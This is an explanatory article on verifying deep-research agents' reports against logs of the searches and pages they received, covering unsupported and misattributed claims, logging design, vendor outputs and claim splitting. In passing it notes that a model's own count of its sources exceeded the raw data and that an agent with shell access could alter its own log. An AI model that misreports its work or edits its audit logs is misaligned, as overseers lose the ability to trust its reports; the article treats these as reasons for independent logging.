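# Checking a research agent's report against the pages it read

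## What it means to check a report against the agent's log

A research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, searches the web, reads pages and writes a report, with little or no human help while it works. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others sell such systems, mostly under the name "deep research". Their reports cite sources and can draw on hundreds of web pages, far more than most readers will open. If someone stored a log of the run, a reader can check each statement more directly by searching the texts the agent received for one that establishes it.

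### One run, step by step

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalises the simplest design, in which the agent has three actions, search, fetch and stop. The agent sends a query to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is the short extract shown under a search result. It then picks an address and fetches the text of that page. It repeats these steps until it stops, then writes the report from the material it has gathered.

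Most systems do more than this. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a run as a series of plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise steps, and divides them by what they produce. Searching and reading return external evidence, while planning, analysing and synthesising produce internal artifacts, meaning text that the model wrote itself. If the agent writes in a note that a policy worked, the note is evidence of what the agent wrote but not evidence about the policy.

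The trajectory is the whole ordered sequence of these steps: plans, searches, pages received, notes and the final report. The log is the stored record of a trajectory and may have gaps. A passage is any stretch of text from a search result or page that the agent received. The trajectory also includes failed fetches, which are common. When Yu and colleagues ran an open-weight model, MiroThinker-30B, on 100 difficult web-browsing tasks, anti-scraping defences accounted for 392 of its 4,666 steps. After such a failure, the agent may have nothing from the page except the snippet that led it there.

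Some designs also split the work between several models. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract information from documents, an aggregator combines their output into a "mini-report" for each sub-task, and a separate writer composes the final text. Such a writer can produce a well-cited report without reading any of the original pages.

### How a report comes to contain things the agent never read

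Nothing in the loop forces the model to write only what it has read. It can also draw on its training, and a sentence from memory looks exactly like a sentence from a page. Yu and colleagues use the term "synthesis hallucination" for report content with weak or no grounding in the retrieved sources. It commonly appears when the requested structure calls for an entry that the evidence cannot fill. With GPT-5 as the judge, they found it in 25 of 100 runs of one research framework (Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5) and in 80 of 100 runs of another (Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash). The two setups differ in both framework and model, so the gap is hard to interpret.

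A model can write the citation from memory as well as the sentence. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) documents a case in which the model gave the address of an official website from its training data, although the site no longer existed.

Other errors start from a page that the agent did read. A sentence may overstate its source, for example by presenting a trial in one hospital as a finding about hospitals in general, or by leaving out a "may". The model may also merge sources, attaching a figure from one page to the year or country on another. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) suspect that merging gets worse as the agent reads more. In *Cited but Not Verified*, they had agents write cited reports and then compared each cited sentence with the page behind its link. As they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed this factual check fell from 79% to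 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The comparison could not confirm that merging caused the decline, because a sentence that fails the check might blend two sources, be invented, or be accurate but linked to the wrong page.

Wrong links are easy to produce. One reason, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), is that retrieval systems tend to rank texts by similarity of content. A query about whether a treatment relieves a symptom will bring up papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. The paper gives the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose planned syntheses were correct but whose citations for the reaction conditions led to papers that had used other catalysts or substrates. A reader who only glances at such a citation can miss the error because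 the cited paper is on the right subject.

### Support, and how it differs from truth

Sorting these cases requires a definition of support that does not depend on how relevant a source looks. The usual one is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence s is attributable to a source A if an ordinary reader with A in front of them would affirm the statement "According to A, s."

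The definition starts with propositions that stand alone, then extends to sentences whose meaning depends on context. For example, a checker can't test "It fell by a third the following year" without first working out what fell and when. The unit of checking is therefore the claim, which is one checkable statement taken from the report and worded so that a reader can understand it alone. The "ordinary reader" is an idealisation, and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that any practical version must relax it. In practice, a few annotators or another model do the reading.

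The test is stricter than it may look, because a statement can share a topic or a number with the source and still fail. Passing does not establish that A is right, since attribution does not entail correctness, as Gao, Dai and colleagues noted in *RARR* (2022). Suppose a local history page gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and the bridge in fact opened in 1932. A report that gives 1931 passes the test against that page even though it is wrong, and a report that gives the correct year fails.

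A claim is supported if a careful reader would accept it on the logged passages alone, and unsupported if no logged passage establishes it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to whole trajectories and uses the harsher word "fabrication" for unsupported claims. "Unsupported" seems better, because a model that correctly remembers the year of the bridge has not made anything up.

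The result of the check depends on what A includes. A can be only the documents that the claim cites, or everything the agent received. This choice is the evidence scope of the check. Zhan and colleagues use both scopes in turn. They first compare a claim with the documents it cites. If the claim fails and has an explicit citation, they compare it with every document the agent retrieved. A claim that fails the first comparison but passes the second is misattributed, meaning that the agent had the evidence but cited the wrong documents. Whoever repairs the report can fix a misattributed claim by changing its citation, but has to find new evidence for an unsupported claim or delete it.

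### An invented example

The following run is invented, figures included. A user asks an agent about the market for heat pumps in some country, and the log of the run holds three sources:

- **Page A** opened normally. It gives heat-pump sales of 40,000 in 2023 and 52,000 in 2024.
- **Page B** opened normally. According to its text, some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks.
- **Page C** failed to open. The log has only the search snippet, according to which the subsidy drove the rise in sales.

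The agent's report contains four claims:

1. Sales rose 30%. (The citation is to page A.)
2. Buyers wait 12 weeks on average. (The citation is to page B.)
3. The subsidy caused the rise. (The citation is to page A.)
4. The scheme began in April 2022. (There is no citation.)

### Three things to compare a report with

People who "verify" a report like this one may be doing any of three things, depending on what they compare it with.

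A log check compares the report with the passages the agent received during the run, to see whether they gave it grounds for what it wrote. For the heat-pump report, those passages are page A, page B and one snippet. The check excludes the full text of page C, however informative, because the agent never received it.

A link check fetches the cited pages again and compares the report with them. Onweller and colleagues use this method, as does *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), where about 15% of the addresses returned an error and dropped out of the calculations that needed page text. A link check tests whether a reader who clicks on the citation now will find support for the claim. This is useful because readers click on links and hardly ever see logs. The method also needs no cooperation from whoever ran the agent. That is an advantage because, of the 24 runnable autonomous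 research systems coded in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A page fetched today is different evidence from the page the agent received. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) tried to refetch the web pages cited in 6,156 claim-source pairs from ExpertQA, a dataset that preserves the evidence passages as they stood in 2023. In 11.0% of the pairs the link was dead, and in another 36.4% the fetch failed openly, for instance because the site refused the request. The remaining 52.6% returned status 200, the web's code for success, but many of these were bot challenges, empty page frames or unrelated homepages. Only 40.5% of all pairs led to a usable page.

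Zhang took live pairs whose 2023 passage had supported the claim and measured how often the current page no longer supported it. The rate was 21.9% when counting every status-200 response as the page, and 5.8% after removing unusable responses. Anyone who checks links without removing those responses will blame reports for many citations that were sound when the agent made them. A language model judged the support, and all requests came from one location, so the exact rates would differ in another setting.

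Even the lower figure covers only pages that lost the supporting content, and pages change far more often than that. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites earlier work which found that more than three quarters of the web references in scholarly papers led to content that had changed since the citation. Most edits presumably leave the relevant sentence alone. But in the heat-pump case, a statistics office might revise its 2024 figure a month after the run, and a link check would then compare claim 1 with a number the agent never received.

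Checking quickly does not fully solve this, because what a site returns also depends on the software requesting the page. Zhang requested the same pages with a simple downloader and with a full browser. The downloader's version was unusable for 11.4% of the pages whose main content the browser obtained, and the browser failed to get the main content for 6.5% of the pages where the downloader succeeded. An agent and its checker can therefore get different text from the same address, even if they request it in the same minute.

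A link check also cannot show whether the agent opened the page. An address the agent gives from memory may well lead to a live page that supports the claim. Dead links don't settle the question either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides them into "stale" addresses, which have a snapshot in the Wayback Machine (a public archive of old web pages), and "hallucinated" ones, which have none. A snapshot proves that the page once existed, but not that the agent read it during this run. A missing snapshot could also mean that the archive never saved a real page.

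An open-web check searches for evidence independently of the report's own sources to establish, as far as anyone can, whether a claim is correct. In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an agent to extract statements about numbers, dates, places, people and events, search the web for each one, and label it Right, Wrong or Unknown. This method covers claims that carry no citation, such as claim 4 about the start of the scheme, which a link check has to skip. It can also catch errors that a report faithfully repeats from a bad source. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) stress in *DeepFact* that citation checking can miss such errors. An open-web check is probably the most important check for someone about to act on a report.

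Checking a claim against the open web reveals little about the research itself. If the scheme did begin in April 2022, claim 4 is labeled Right whether the agent found the date on a government page, remembered it or guessed. Only the log can help distinguish these cases, and only partly, because a model may remember something it has also read. The two checks together are more informative than either one alone. They can suggest a bad source when the log supports a claim that is wrong, or memory or luck when a claim is right but the log doesn't support it. Neither memory nor luck gives much reason to trust the next claim.

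The log is useful for checking a report because it preserves the text as the agent received it, but not all logs contain that text. According to Rasheed and colleagues, typical agent logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but don't link individual claims to their evidence. The checker has to make those links. Commercial systems often expose even less. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct trajectories from what the products showed in their web interfaces, and they treat the result as a proxy for the real process. If the log lacks a page that the agent received, a claim based on that page will look unsupported, and the checker can't detect the mistake from the log.

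## Recording what the agent searched for and read

Gaps other than a missing page can also change a verdict. The table lists what a log must contain for anyone to check a report against it, and what goes wrong without each item. The claims and pages in the table come from the invented heat-pump report.

| Item in the log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, as the model received it | A fact that the user supplied looks like one from the model's memory. |
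| Each query | A checker cannot judge a claim such as "no regional figures exist". The agent may have searched and found nothing, or never searched. |
| The snippets that came back | Claim 3 comes out as unsupported. It is really misattributed, because the snippet for page C supports it and the citation is to page A. |
| The page text, as the model received it | Only a link check can test claim 1, against a page that may have changed since. |
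| Failed fetches | Page C has an address and no text. The checker cannot tell a failed fetch from a hole in the log, so it cannot safely call a claim about that page unsupported. |
| Subagents' runs | If a subagent read page A, the main log holds only the subagent's summary. The checker must either treat a model's own text as evidence or reject claim 1. |
| Notes | Claim 2 is still unsupported, but nobody can find out whether "on average" first appeared in a note or in the report. |
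| Drafts | A mistake that crept in during editing looks like a mistake in the research. |
| Times and order | A page that the agent opened after writing a sentence counts as grounds for that sentence. |

The page text is the hardest item to record because the model rarely reads exactly what the site sends. A fetching tool typically strips out menus and scripts and cuts long pages to a fixed length. Some systems then have a second model summarise what remains. Anthropic added a filtering step in February 2026. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can now write and run code that filters search results before they reach its context window, the text the model has in front of it.

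Software that records too early in this chain stores text the model never received. If page A is long and its 2024 figure comes after the cut, claim 1 passes against a log of the whole page, although the model must have found the figure elsewhere or generated it without a source. Software that records too late may store only another model's summary of page B. If that summary turned "some installers report" into a general statement, claim 2 may pass because it matches the summary rather than the page. It is safer to store both versions and note which model received each.

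A log needs more than the status code to show that a search failed. When Claude's search tool hits an error such as a rate limit, Anthropic's API still returns code 200 and puts the error in the body of the response. A logger that keeps only the code would record a successful search with no results, and a checker might take that as evidence that there was nothing to find.

### Why the software should write the log

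An agent's own account of its research is the easiest record to get, but it is more output from the model being checked. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, by an independent developer who tests OpenAI's web search, reports that a model's own count of its sources often exceeds the number in the raw data from the API (application programming interface, which lets other software use the model). The two counts came from separate scripts using different interfaces, so this is weak evidence about any single run. Still, software can take the source addresses directly from the response, so there is little reason to rely on the model's count.

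*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant, an application that runs on a scientist's own computer with whichever model the scientist chooses. It keeps the two kinds of record separate. The agent writes a lab notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application writes the log from the same stream of events that updates the screen, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log.

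Every action adds one line to the log, and the application never changes earlier lines. Each line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote. Each file gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents with the standard function SHA-256. Changing a single character changes the code, so a matching fingerprint shows that a file is the same one the agent used.

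The application also labels how it knows that a step touched a file:

- **Observed** means that the tool named the file, or that comparing the folder before and after a command revealed the change.
- **Inferred** means that a neighbouring step could also have made the change.
- **Declared** means that there is only the model's word for it. The application never upgrades this label.

The same labels would suit web research. A page that the fetching tool returned would be labeled "observed", and a page that only the model's output mentions as read would be labeled "declared".

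The design has some gaps as a log for checking claims. The listed fields cover a tool's inputs and the files it touched, so the text of a web page would have to come from a saved file or the conversation history. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy of page A is the right one, but nobody can recover the page from it. The application also stores at most 4 KB of a tool's inputs per step (several hundred words) and keeps a shortened preview of anything longer. Agents often save a draft by passing its whole text to a file-writing tool, so this limit would cut many drafts short. The application reconstructs subagents' work afterwards from their own records, but only one level deep, so if a subagent delegates part of its task, the main log has no trace of that work.

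The log is also not strictly separate from the agent. The agent can run commands with the same permissions as the researcher, and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, so a command could presumably alter it, even though no tool exists for that purpose. Storing a copy somewhere the agent can't reach would be a simple precaution.

Brueckner and colleagues tested the application, but they didn't measure how complete or accurate its log is. They gave 20 research prompts to K-Dense BYOK and two commercial platforms and scored the output files. One of the commercial platforms, Claude Science, used the same model as K-Dense BYOK. All 20 of K-Dense BYOK's outputs included a record of the software environment, and none of Claude Science's did. However, the agent wrote those records itself, and the application's own log does not yet capture the environment. All of the researchers work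 for the company that makes K-Dense BYOK.

### Tying a claim to its run

Even a complete log doesn't establish that a given sentence came out of the run it describes. Someone could pair a claim from one run with the log of another, and both would look valid separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, try to prevent this by attaching a receipt to each claim. The software builds the receipt in four steps:

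1. It records where the claim stands in the agent's output (the event, the text field, and the first and last character) and computes a SHA-256 code for the claim.
2. It lists the passages behind the claim, each with its document, position, exact wording and code.
3. It computes one code for the ordered history of events up to and including the answer.
4. It combines all of these with a code for the manifest, which identifies the run and the version of the sources.

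Leaving out a fixed label at the start, the combined code is

D = SHA-256(E ‖ c ‖ p ‖ R ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the parts end to end, E is the code for the event history, c the code for the claim, p the claim's position, R the code for the list of passages and m the code for the manifest. Swapping any part for one from another run changes D, and a verifier that recomputes it will notice.

To test this, Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim to another run or replacing a source with a different version. The verifier caught 1,275 of them. Simpler records exposed far fewer transplanted claims. A citation plus a separate log exposed only 18%, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, compared with 99% for the full receipt. Writing, verifying and reloading a receipt takes about two milliseconds per run.

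In a second test, Hu and colleagues damaged 16 valid receipts in nine ways each, for example by altering a quote, reordering events or removing evidence. The verifier rejected all 144. They then replaced the claims with false ones that shared many words with the cited passage, and the verifier accepted all 16. This was expected, because the test used a crude rule that counted a claim as supported if at least half of its words occurred in the passage. Under that rule, "sales fell from 52,000 to 40,000" would pass against a page that reports a rise from 40,000 to 52,000. A receipt can establish which passage was cited for a claim, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports it.

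The receipts also depend on the software recording events accurately, because hashing protects a record only against later changes. The software computes the code for the event history after the agent has answered, so if it had logged the wrong page text, it would produce a valid receipt for that text.

### What the commercial products return

The vendor of a commercial agent records what the agent does and decides how much of that record to share. The developer documentation for OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google products mostly describes page addresses, search steps and short extracts. The documented standard output does not include the full text of pages in readable form.

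According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, a response lists each search, each page the model opened and each search within a page, followed by the final answer. In the guide's example, a search includes its query, and a citation consists of an address, a title and two positions in the answer. The positions show a checker which words in the answer the citation covers, but not which passage on the page supports them. The entries for opened pages don't seem to identify the passage either. OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, documents the same kind of entry in *OutputWebSearchCallItem*. Its example of a search within a page contains the address and the search pattern but no page text.

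Developers can also request the sources of each search, using an option described in OpenAI's *Websocket events*. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, by the same independent tester, treats the source list as covering every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite. This affects the evidence scope, because a checker that has only the cited pages cannot identify a misattributed claim. OpenAI's *Input Items* also lists an option called "web_search_call.results", whose name suggests that it returns the results themselves. A developer who wants a log should try both options and save the response promptly, since OpenAI keeps data from background runs for only about ten minutes.

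The list of steps can still be incomplete. *Multiple issues using `web_search_preview` with gpt-5*, a developer's August 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, shows a response in which the query field of a search was empty. In ChatGPT, an intermediate model may ask the user some questions before the research starts, and then rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt. The research model works from the rewritten prompt, so the log should start with that prompt rather than the user's own words.

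Anthropic returns page content that the developer cannot read. In Anthropic's example of a search, the query, address and title are in plain text, but the content is an encrypted block, which the developer has to send back in later turns so that Claude can cite from it. Google Cloud's *Web search*, which covers Claude models on Google's platform, also describes the results as encrypted. Readable page text appears only with citations, as an extract of up to 150 characters. That could be enough to catch claim 2, because the extract might include the words "some installers". But a claim without a citation has no extract to check, and an important qualification may be just outside the extract.

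AIsa's *post perplexity sonar deep research*, a reseller's reference page for Perplexity's research model, says the model returns the report, its citations, a set of search results and the number of queries, which doesn't show what the agent searched for. Perplexity also sells a separate search service. TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, the documentation of a third-party software library, lists a title, address, snippet and dates for each of that service's results. If the research model's results have the same form, a developer could check claims only against snippets.

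Google's research agent returns a series of steps, the last of which is the report. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* explains how to request a research plan before the run and summaries of the model's thinking during it. The plan and summaries can help explain why the agent looked where it did, but, like notes, they can't support a claim. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes the output as a detailed report with inline citations.

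A developer can avoid some of these limits by supplying the search tool. OpenAI's research models can use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting programs to AI models, without using OpenAI's own web search. If the developer's server runs the searches and fetches the pages, it can store each query and the exact text it sent back. The vendor's software might still shorten that text before the model reads it, but this record leaves much less uncertainty about what the model read than a list of addresses does.

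### Rebuilding a log from a web interface

People who use these products through a website rather than the API have only what appears on the screen. Zhan and colleagues worked from what the website showed when they built DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 research tasks designed to provoke unsupported claims and other errors.

These pages mix together the model's reasoning, its searches and the addresses it visited. Zhan and colleagues wrote parsers for the pages and used language models to separate the material into loops of planning, searching and summarising. They then compared the plans, queries, addresses, summaries and citations with the page as a browser displays it, looking for anything the parser had added, dropped or reordered.

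This comparison was part of a wider audit of the evaluation method. Two annotators reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 actions and claims. They found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round, 46% in the second and 4% in the third, with corrections to the system after each round. These figures also include errors in splitting text into claims and in judging the agent's actions, so they don't give an error rate for the parser alone. The 4% may also be too low, because the annotators seem to have used the same 20 trajectories in every round. Even so, the 71% is a good reason not to trust an automatic reconstruction that nobody has compared with the original page.

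A perfectly parsed log can still be incomplete, because the comparison can't detect a step that the vendor never displayed. Grok's interface showed no planning steps, so Zhan and colleagues could not score how well its plans followed the user's request. Tracing how one error led to another required even more detail, and of the six agents in the study, only those from Google, OpenAI and Salesforce showed enough intermediate plans and summaries.

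If the interface shows only addresses, anyone rebuilding a log also has to fetch the pages again to get their text, and the check then has the same weaknesses as a link check. The rebuilt log should mark this text with the date of the new fetch, so that nobody later mistakes it for what the agent read.

### Merging logs from different systems

Researchers who run open agent frameworks can keep the full logs, but each framework has its own format. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to combine two of these formats for TELBench, a benchmark for locating errors in an agent's trajectory. They ran 465 tasks with three models in both MiroFlow and OAgent, producing 2,790 trajectories. Both frameworks used the same search and page-reading services, so differences between the runs were less likely to come from the tools.

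The raw logs contained a lot of material about the running of the software, such as repeated tool calls, usage counts and message wrappers. Where logs listed events in chronological order, Wang and colleagues kept that order and combined each tool call with its result. This helps with checking claims because the checker does not have to match each query to the snippets it returned.

Other logs were nested, with a manager agent handing tasks to subagents. Wang and colleagues put the subagents' actions into the main sequence and treated the manager's messages mainly as summaries that give context. In the heat-pump run, the merged log would show a subagent opening page A, then the page's text, and only later the manager's statement that sales had risen 30%. A checker that had only the manager's messages would see the statement but not the figures it was based on.

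They then grouped the units into longer spans, each covering one local goal such as finding a source or comparing candidates. A new span began when the agent changed something such as its search target or the period it was asking about. Rewritten queries and retries with the same goal stayed in the same span. Trajectories in the finished benchmark average about 12 spans, which makes them much easier to read than the raw logs.

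Merging logs can't restore what the frameworks failed to record. Wang and colleagues found errors in 1,890 trajectories and kept 1,000 of them for the benchmark. Their reasons for filtering included missing records, incomplete tool outputs, very short runs, and errors that nobody could verify from the trajectory. It is useful to keep the raw logs as well as the merged ones, because the repeated tool calls that clutter a log may be the only trace of a failed fetch.

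## Splitting the report into claims that can be checked

A report's sentences often contain several claims that need to be checked separately. Suppose the heat-pump agent had written, "Sales rose 30% after the government introduced a subsidy in April 2022." Page A supports the rise, but nothing in the log supports the date. A single verdict on the sentence would either hide the unsupported date or cast doubt on the supported 30% figure.

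Checkers can be too lenient with sentences that make several claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists a recurring error in which the model treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it when the evidence supported only some of them.

The usual remedy is to split sentences into "atomic" claims, an idea from FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring machine-written biographies fact by fact. But there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York, which yields one claim per state but could be split further into claims such as "California exists".

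A splitter therefore needs rules about where to stop. For DeepHalluBench, Zhan and colleagues used three criteria:

- Indivisibility: each claim states one fact. The splitter separates only parallel items, so "Meta has roles in Menlo Park and Seattle" becomes two claims.
- Context independence: a reader can test the claim without seeing the text around it. The splitter replaces "it" or "this role" with the name of the thing.
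- Preservation of conditions: qualifiers stay attached to what they qualify. A claim about the oldest closed issue with a certain label must not become one claim about the oldest issue and another about the label.

The first and third criteria pull against each other, because every extra cut is another chance to detach a condition.

### Claimify, stage by stage

Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, goes through the report one sentence at a time. At each stage, a language model receives the sentence, the user's question and some of the neighbouring sentences. VeriTrail, a method for tracing claims back through intermediate text, also uses Claimify.

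1. **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and removes the rest. If a sentence describes a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the figure stays and "mind blowing" goes. Advice, opinion and speculation go too. The model does this three times, and the sentence moves on if at least two attempts find checkable content.
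2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for unclear references, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, a sentence may credit AI with advances in energy and farming at companies A and B without making clear whether both companies did both. If readers would probably agree on the meaning given the context, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
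3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that stand alone. It puts words inferred from the context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets are useful because inferred words are more likely to be wrong than words from the sentence itself.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web search results. They first had three annotators mark which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. This was difficult even for people, whose agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 63% of the sentences used in the comparison contained a claim.

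The table gives the results for the four methods that extract claims, in percent.

| Method | Claims that follow from the source text | Sentences correctly sorted into checkable and not | Checkable details captured | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 79.0 | 56.1 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 63.7 | 92.2 | 78.4 |

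SAFE and DnD capture many details partly because they extract claims from nearly every sentence, including opinions and advice. VeriScore is much more selective and misses 44% of the checkable details. Claimify misses 12%, but the true figure is probably higher because this part of the evaluation excluded sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous. For a log check, missing a claim is usually worse than extracting one too many, because a person can dismiss a pointless flag but nobody will check a claim that was never extracted.

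The last column comes from a test of whether missing context matters in practice. A model wrote a fuller version of each claim, with all the context available. The researchers then searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. A claim failed if the extra context changed the verdict, or if the short version passed on evidence that did not support the full one. With Google as the search engine, about 19% of Claimify's claims failed, and the other methods were only slightly worse. Claimify scored lower on this measure than on the other three in the table.

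GPT-4o did both the extraction and most of the grading. The researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with it. For example, they disagreed with GPT-4o on whether a claim followed from the source text in 5 of 80 cases.

### Carrying the citations over

Each claim also needs citations from the sentence it came from. If the sentence has only one citation, the splitter can copy it to every claim. If it has several, the splitter should use their positions to match them to claims. For example, if a sentence gives a sales figure followed by a link to page A and then a waiting time followed by a link to page B, each claim should keep only the link that follows it. If both links come at the end of the sentence, the splitter has to attach both to each claim. A claim then passes if either page supports it, and the checker shouldn't count the other page as a wrong citation.

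Many claims have no citation in their own sentence, because writers often cite a source once and then keep using it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert-level research reports, sorts claims into six types to deal with this.

| Type | Where the evidence is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | Solar cells passed 45% efficiency in laboratories [1]. |
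| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section | The increase comes from layering different materials. |
| C | A citation in an earlier section | Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. |
| D | None needed, because the sentence repeats the report's own content | A recap of an earlier finding |
| E | None needed, because the claim is common knowledge or the report's own inference | A textbook definition |
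| F | Needed, but nowhere in the report | The panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. |

For a claim of type B or C, a language model picks out the earlier sentences on which the claim depends, and the claim inherits their citations. The set of sources to check for a sentence s is

V(s) = C(s) ∪ ⋃ C(r), for every r in R(s)

where C(s) is the set of citations in the sentence itself and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences on which it depends. The sentence about layering has no citation, but it depends on the sentence about 45% efficiency, so it inherits source [1].

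To test this, Han and colleagues had people extract and classify 728 claims from two reports. GPT-5-mini, chosen for its low cost, found 91% of those claims. It was worse at classifying them by type, with an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of about 68 out of 100. Its score was 79 when it only had to separate types A to C from the rest.

For 131 claims of types B and C that the model had classified correctly, the citations it recovered had a precision of 71%, meaning that roughly three in ten were wrong. A cruder method, which collects every citation within a fixed distance of the claim, found up to 93% of the right citations but also returned many more wrong ones.

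Only 62.5% of the claims that needed checking had their own citation. Han and colleagues estimate that tracing lets the checker reach about 91% of them. That estimate is probably too high, because it seems to account for wrong citations but not for claims the model assigned to the wrong type. The percentages also come from only two reports, which is a small sample.

In DEER, a wrong guess about an uncited claim's source rarely lets a bad claim through, because a later step tests whether the inherited source supports the claim. In a log check, the splitter should also mark which citations are inherited, so that the checker's wrong guesses aren't counted as the report's errors. Otherwise, if the tracing step picks page A for an uncited claim that page B supports, the checker would call the claim misattributed, although the report never cited page A for it.

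DEER does not verify claims of type F, because the report cites no source for them. A checker with a log can compare these claims with everything the agent received. Some will have support that the report did not cite.

### How splitting goes wrong

A claim that loses a qualifier during splitting can pass the check for the wrong reason. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter reduces this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building designer called Miller would support it.

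Splitting a sentence can also easily lose the reason it gives for an event. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) discusses a sentence saying that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron. The splitter produced one claim about the visas and one about the deportations, but left out the reason. Both claims could pass even if Khan's criticism had nothing to do with either action. Repeating the reason in each claim fixes this.

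In their strangest example, the splitter received a false sentence crediting Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It produced claims that the two men had *not* founded these institutions. Because the model had silently corrected the sentence, a checker could approve the claims and miss the original error.

Treating an opinion as a fact can lead the checker to flag a matter of taste as unsupported. For example, a splitter might extract the claim that the American flag is iconic from a sentence about the "iconic" flag and its 50 stars. No passage is likely to establish that claim.

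Other claims never reach the checker. Claimify dropped a sentence that cited CNN on the advantages of solar power, partly because it was unclear whether CNN or the writer had predicted that solar could dominate the US grid. Dropping the sentence also discarded its clear, checkable claim that solar power emits no greenhouse gas.

Zhan and colleagues designed their prompts to exclude speculative statements. They instruct the model to extract nothing from "This approach likely improved performance by 15%", because it contains "likely". This is a serious gap for research reports, where a hedge often marks where the evidence is thin. A better rule for a log check would keep "likely" in the claim and test whether the passages support a statement of that strength.

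These errors are more common with some methods and texts than with others. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen segments that found problems in 11, most of them minor, and no omissions. The most common problem was a slight shift in meaning, with five cases. Correcting the splits barely changed the scores.

A second pass can also help. Hu, Long and Wang had a model look for errors in the splits and rewrite them. On a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised the accuracy of the whole check from 58% to 67% with FActScore's splitting method, which tends to cut too finely. With VeriScore's method, which produces fewer claims, the gain was only one point. (These figures, like those below, are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts.)

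### How finely to split

*Decomposition Dilemmas* mainly examines whether splitting improves verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang combined three splitting methods with three verifiers (models that judge support) on four datasets, and found that no splitting method helped with every verifier and dataset.

Using FActScore to split single statements from Wikipedia raised a weak verifier's accuracy from 55% to 57% but lowered a stronger one's from 80% to 71%. On the longer ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 65% without splitting. It scored 67% when VeriScore split each answer into about five claims and 58% when FActScore split each into almost nine.

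They explain the pattern as a trade-off:

gain = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e)

A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k. The original text has complexity k_o, and the simpler pieces have complexity k_d. The term e is the error from searching for evidence once, and E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for evidence for each piece.

An example with invented numbers shows why strong verifiers gain less from splitting. Suppose e is 5%. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 80% to 90%, it helps overall as long as E is below about 16%. If splitting raises a strong verifier's accuracy only from 90% to 92%, E must be below about 7%. Hu, Long and Wang did not measure E directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining their results than for predicting new ones.

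They did test how the best number of pieces depends on the length of the text. For single-sentence texts, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

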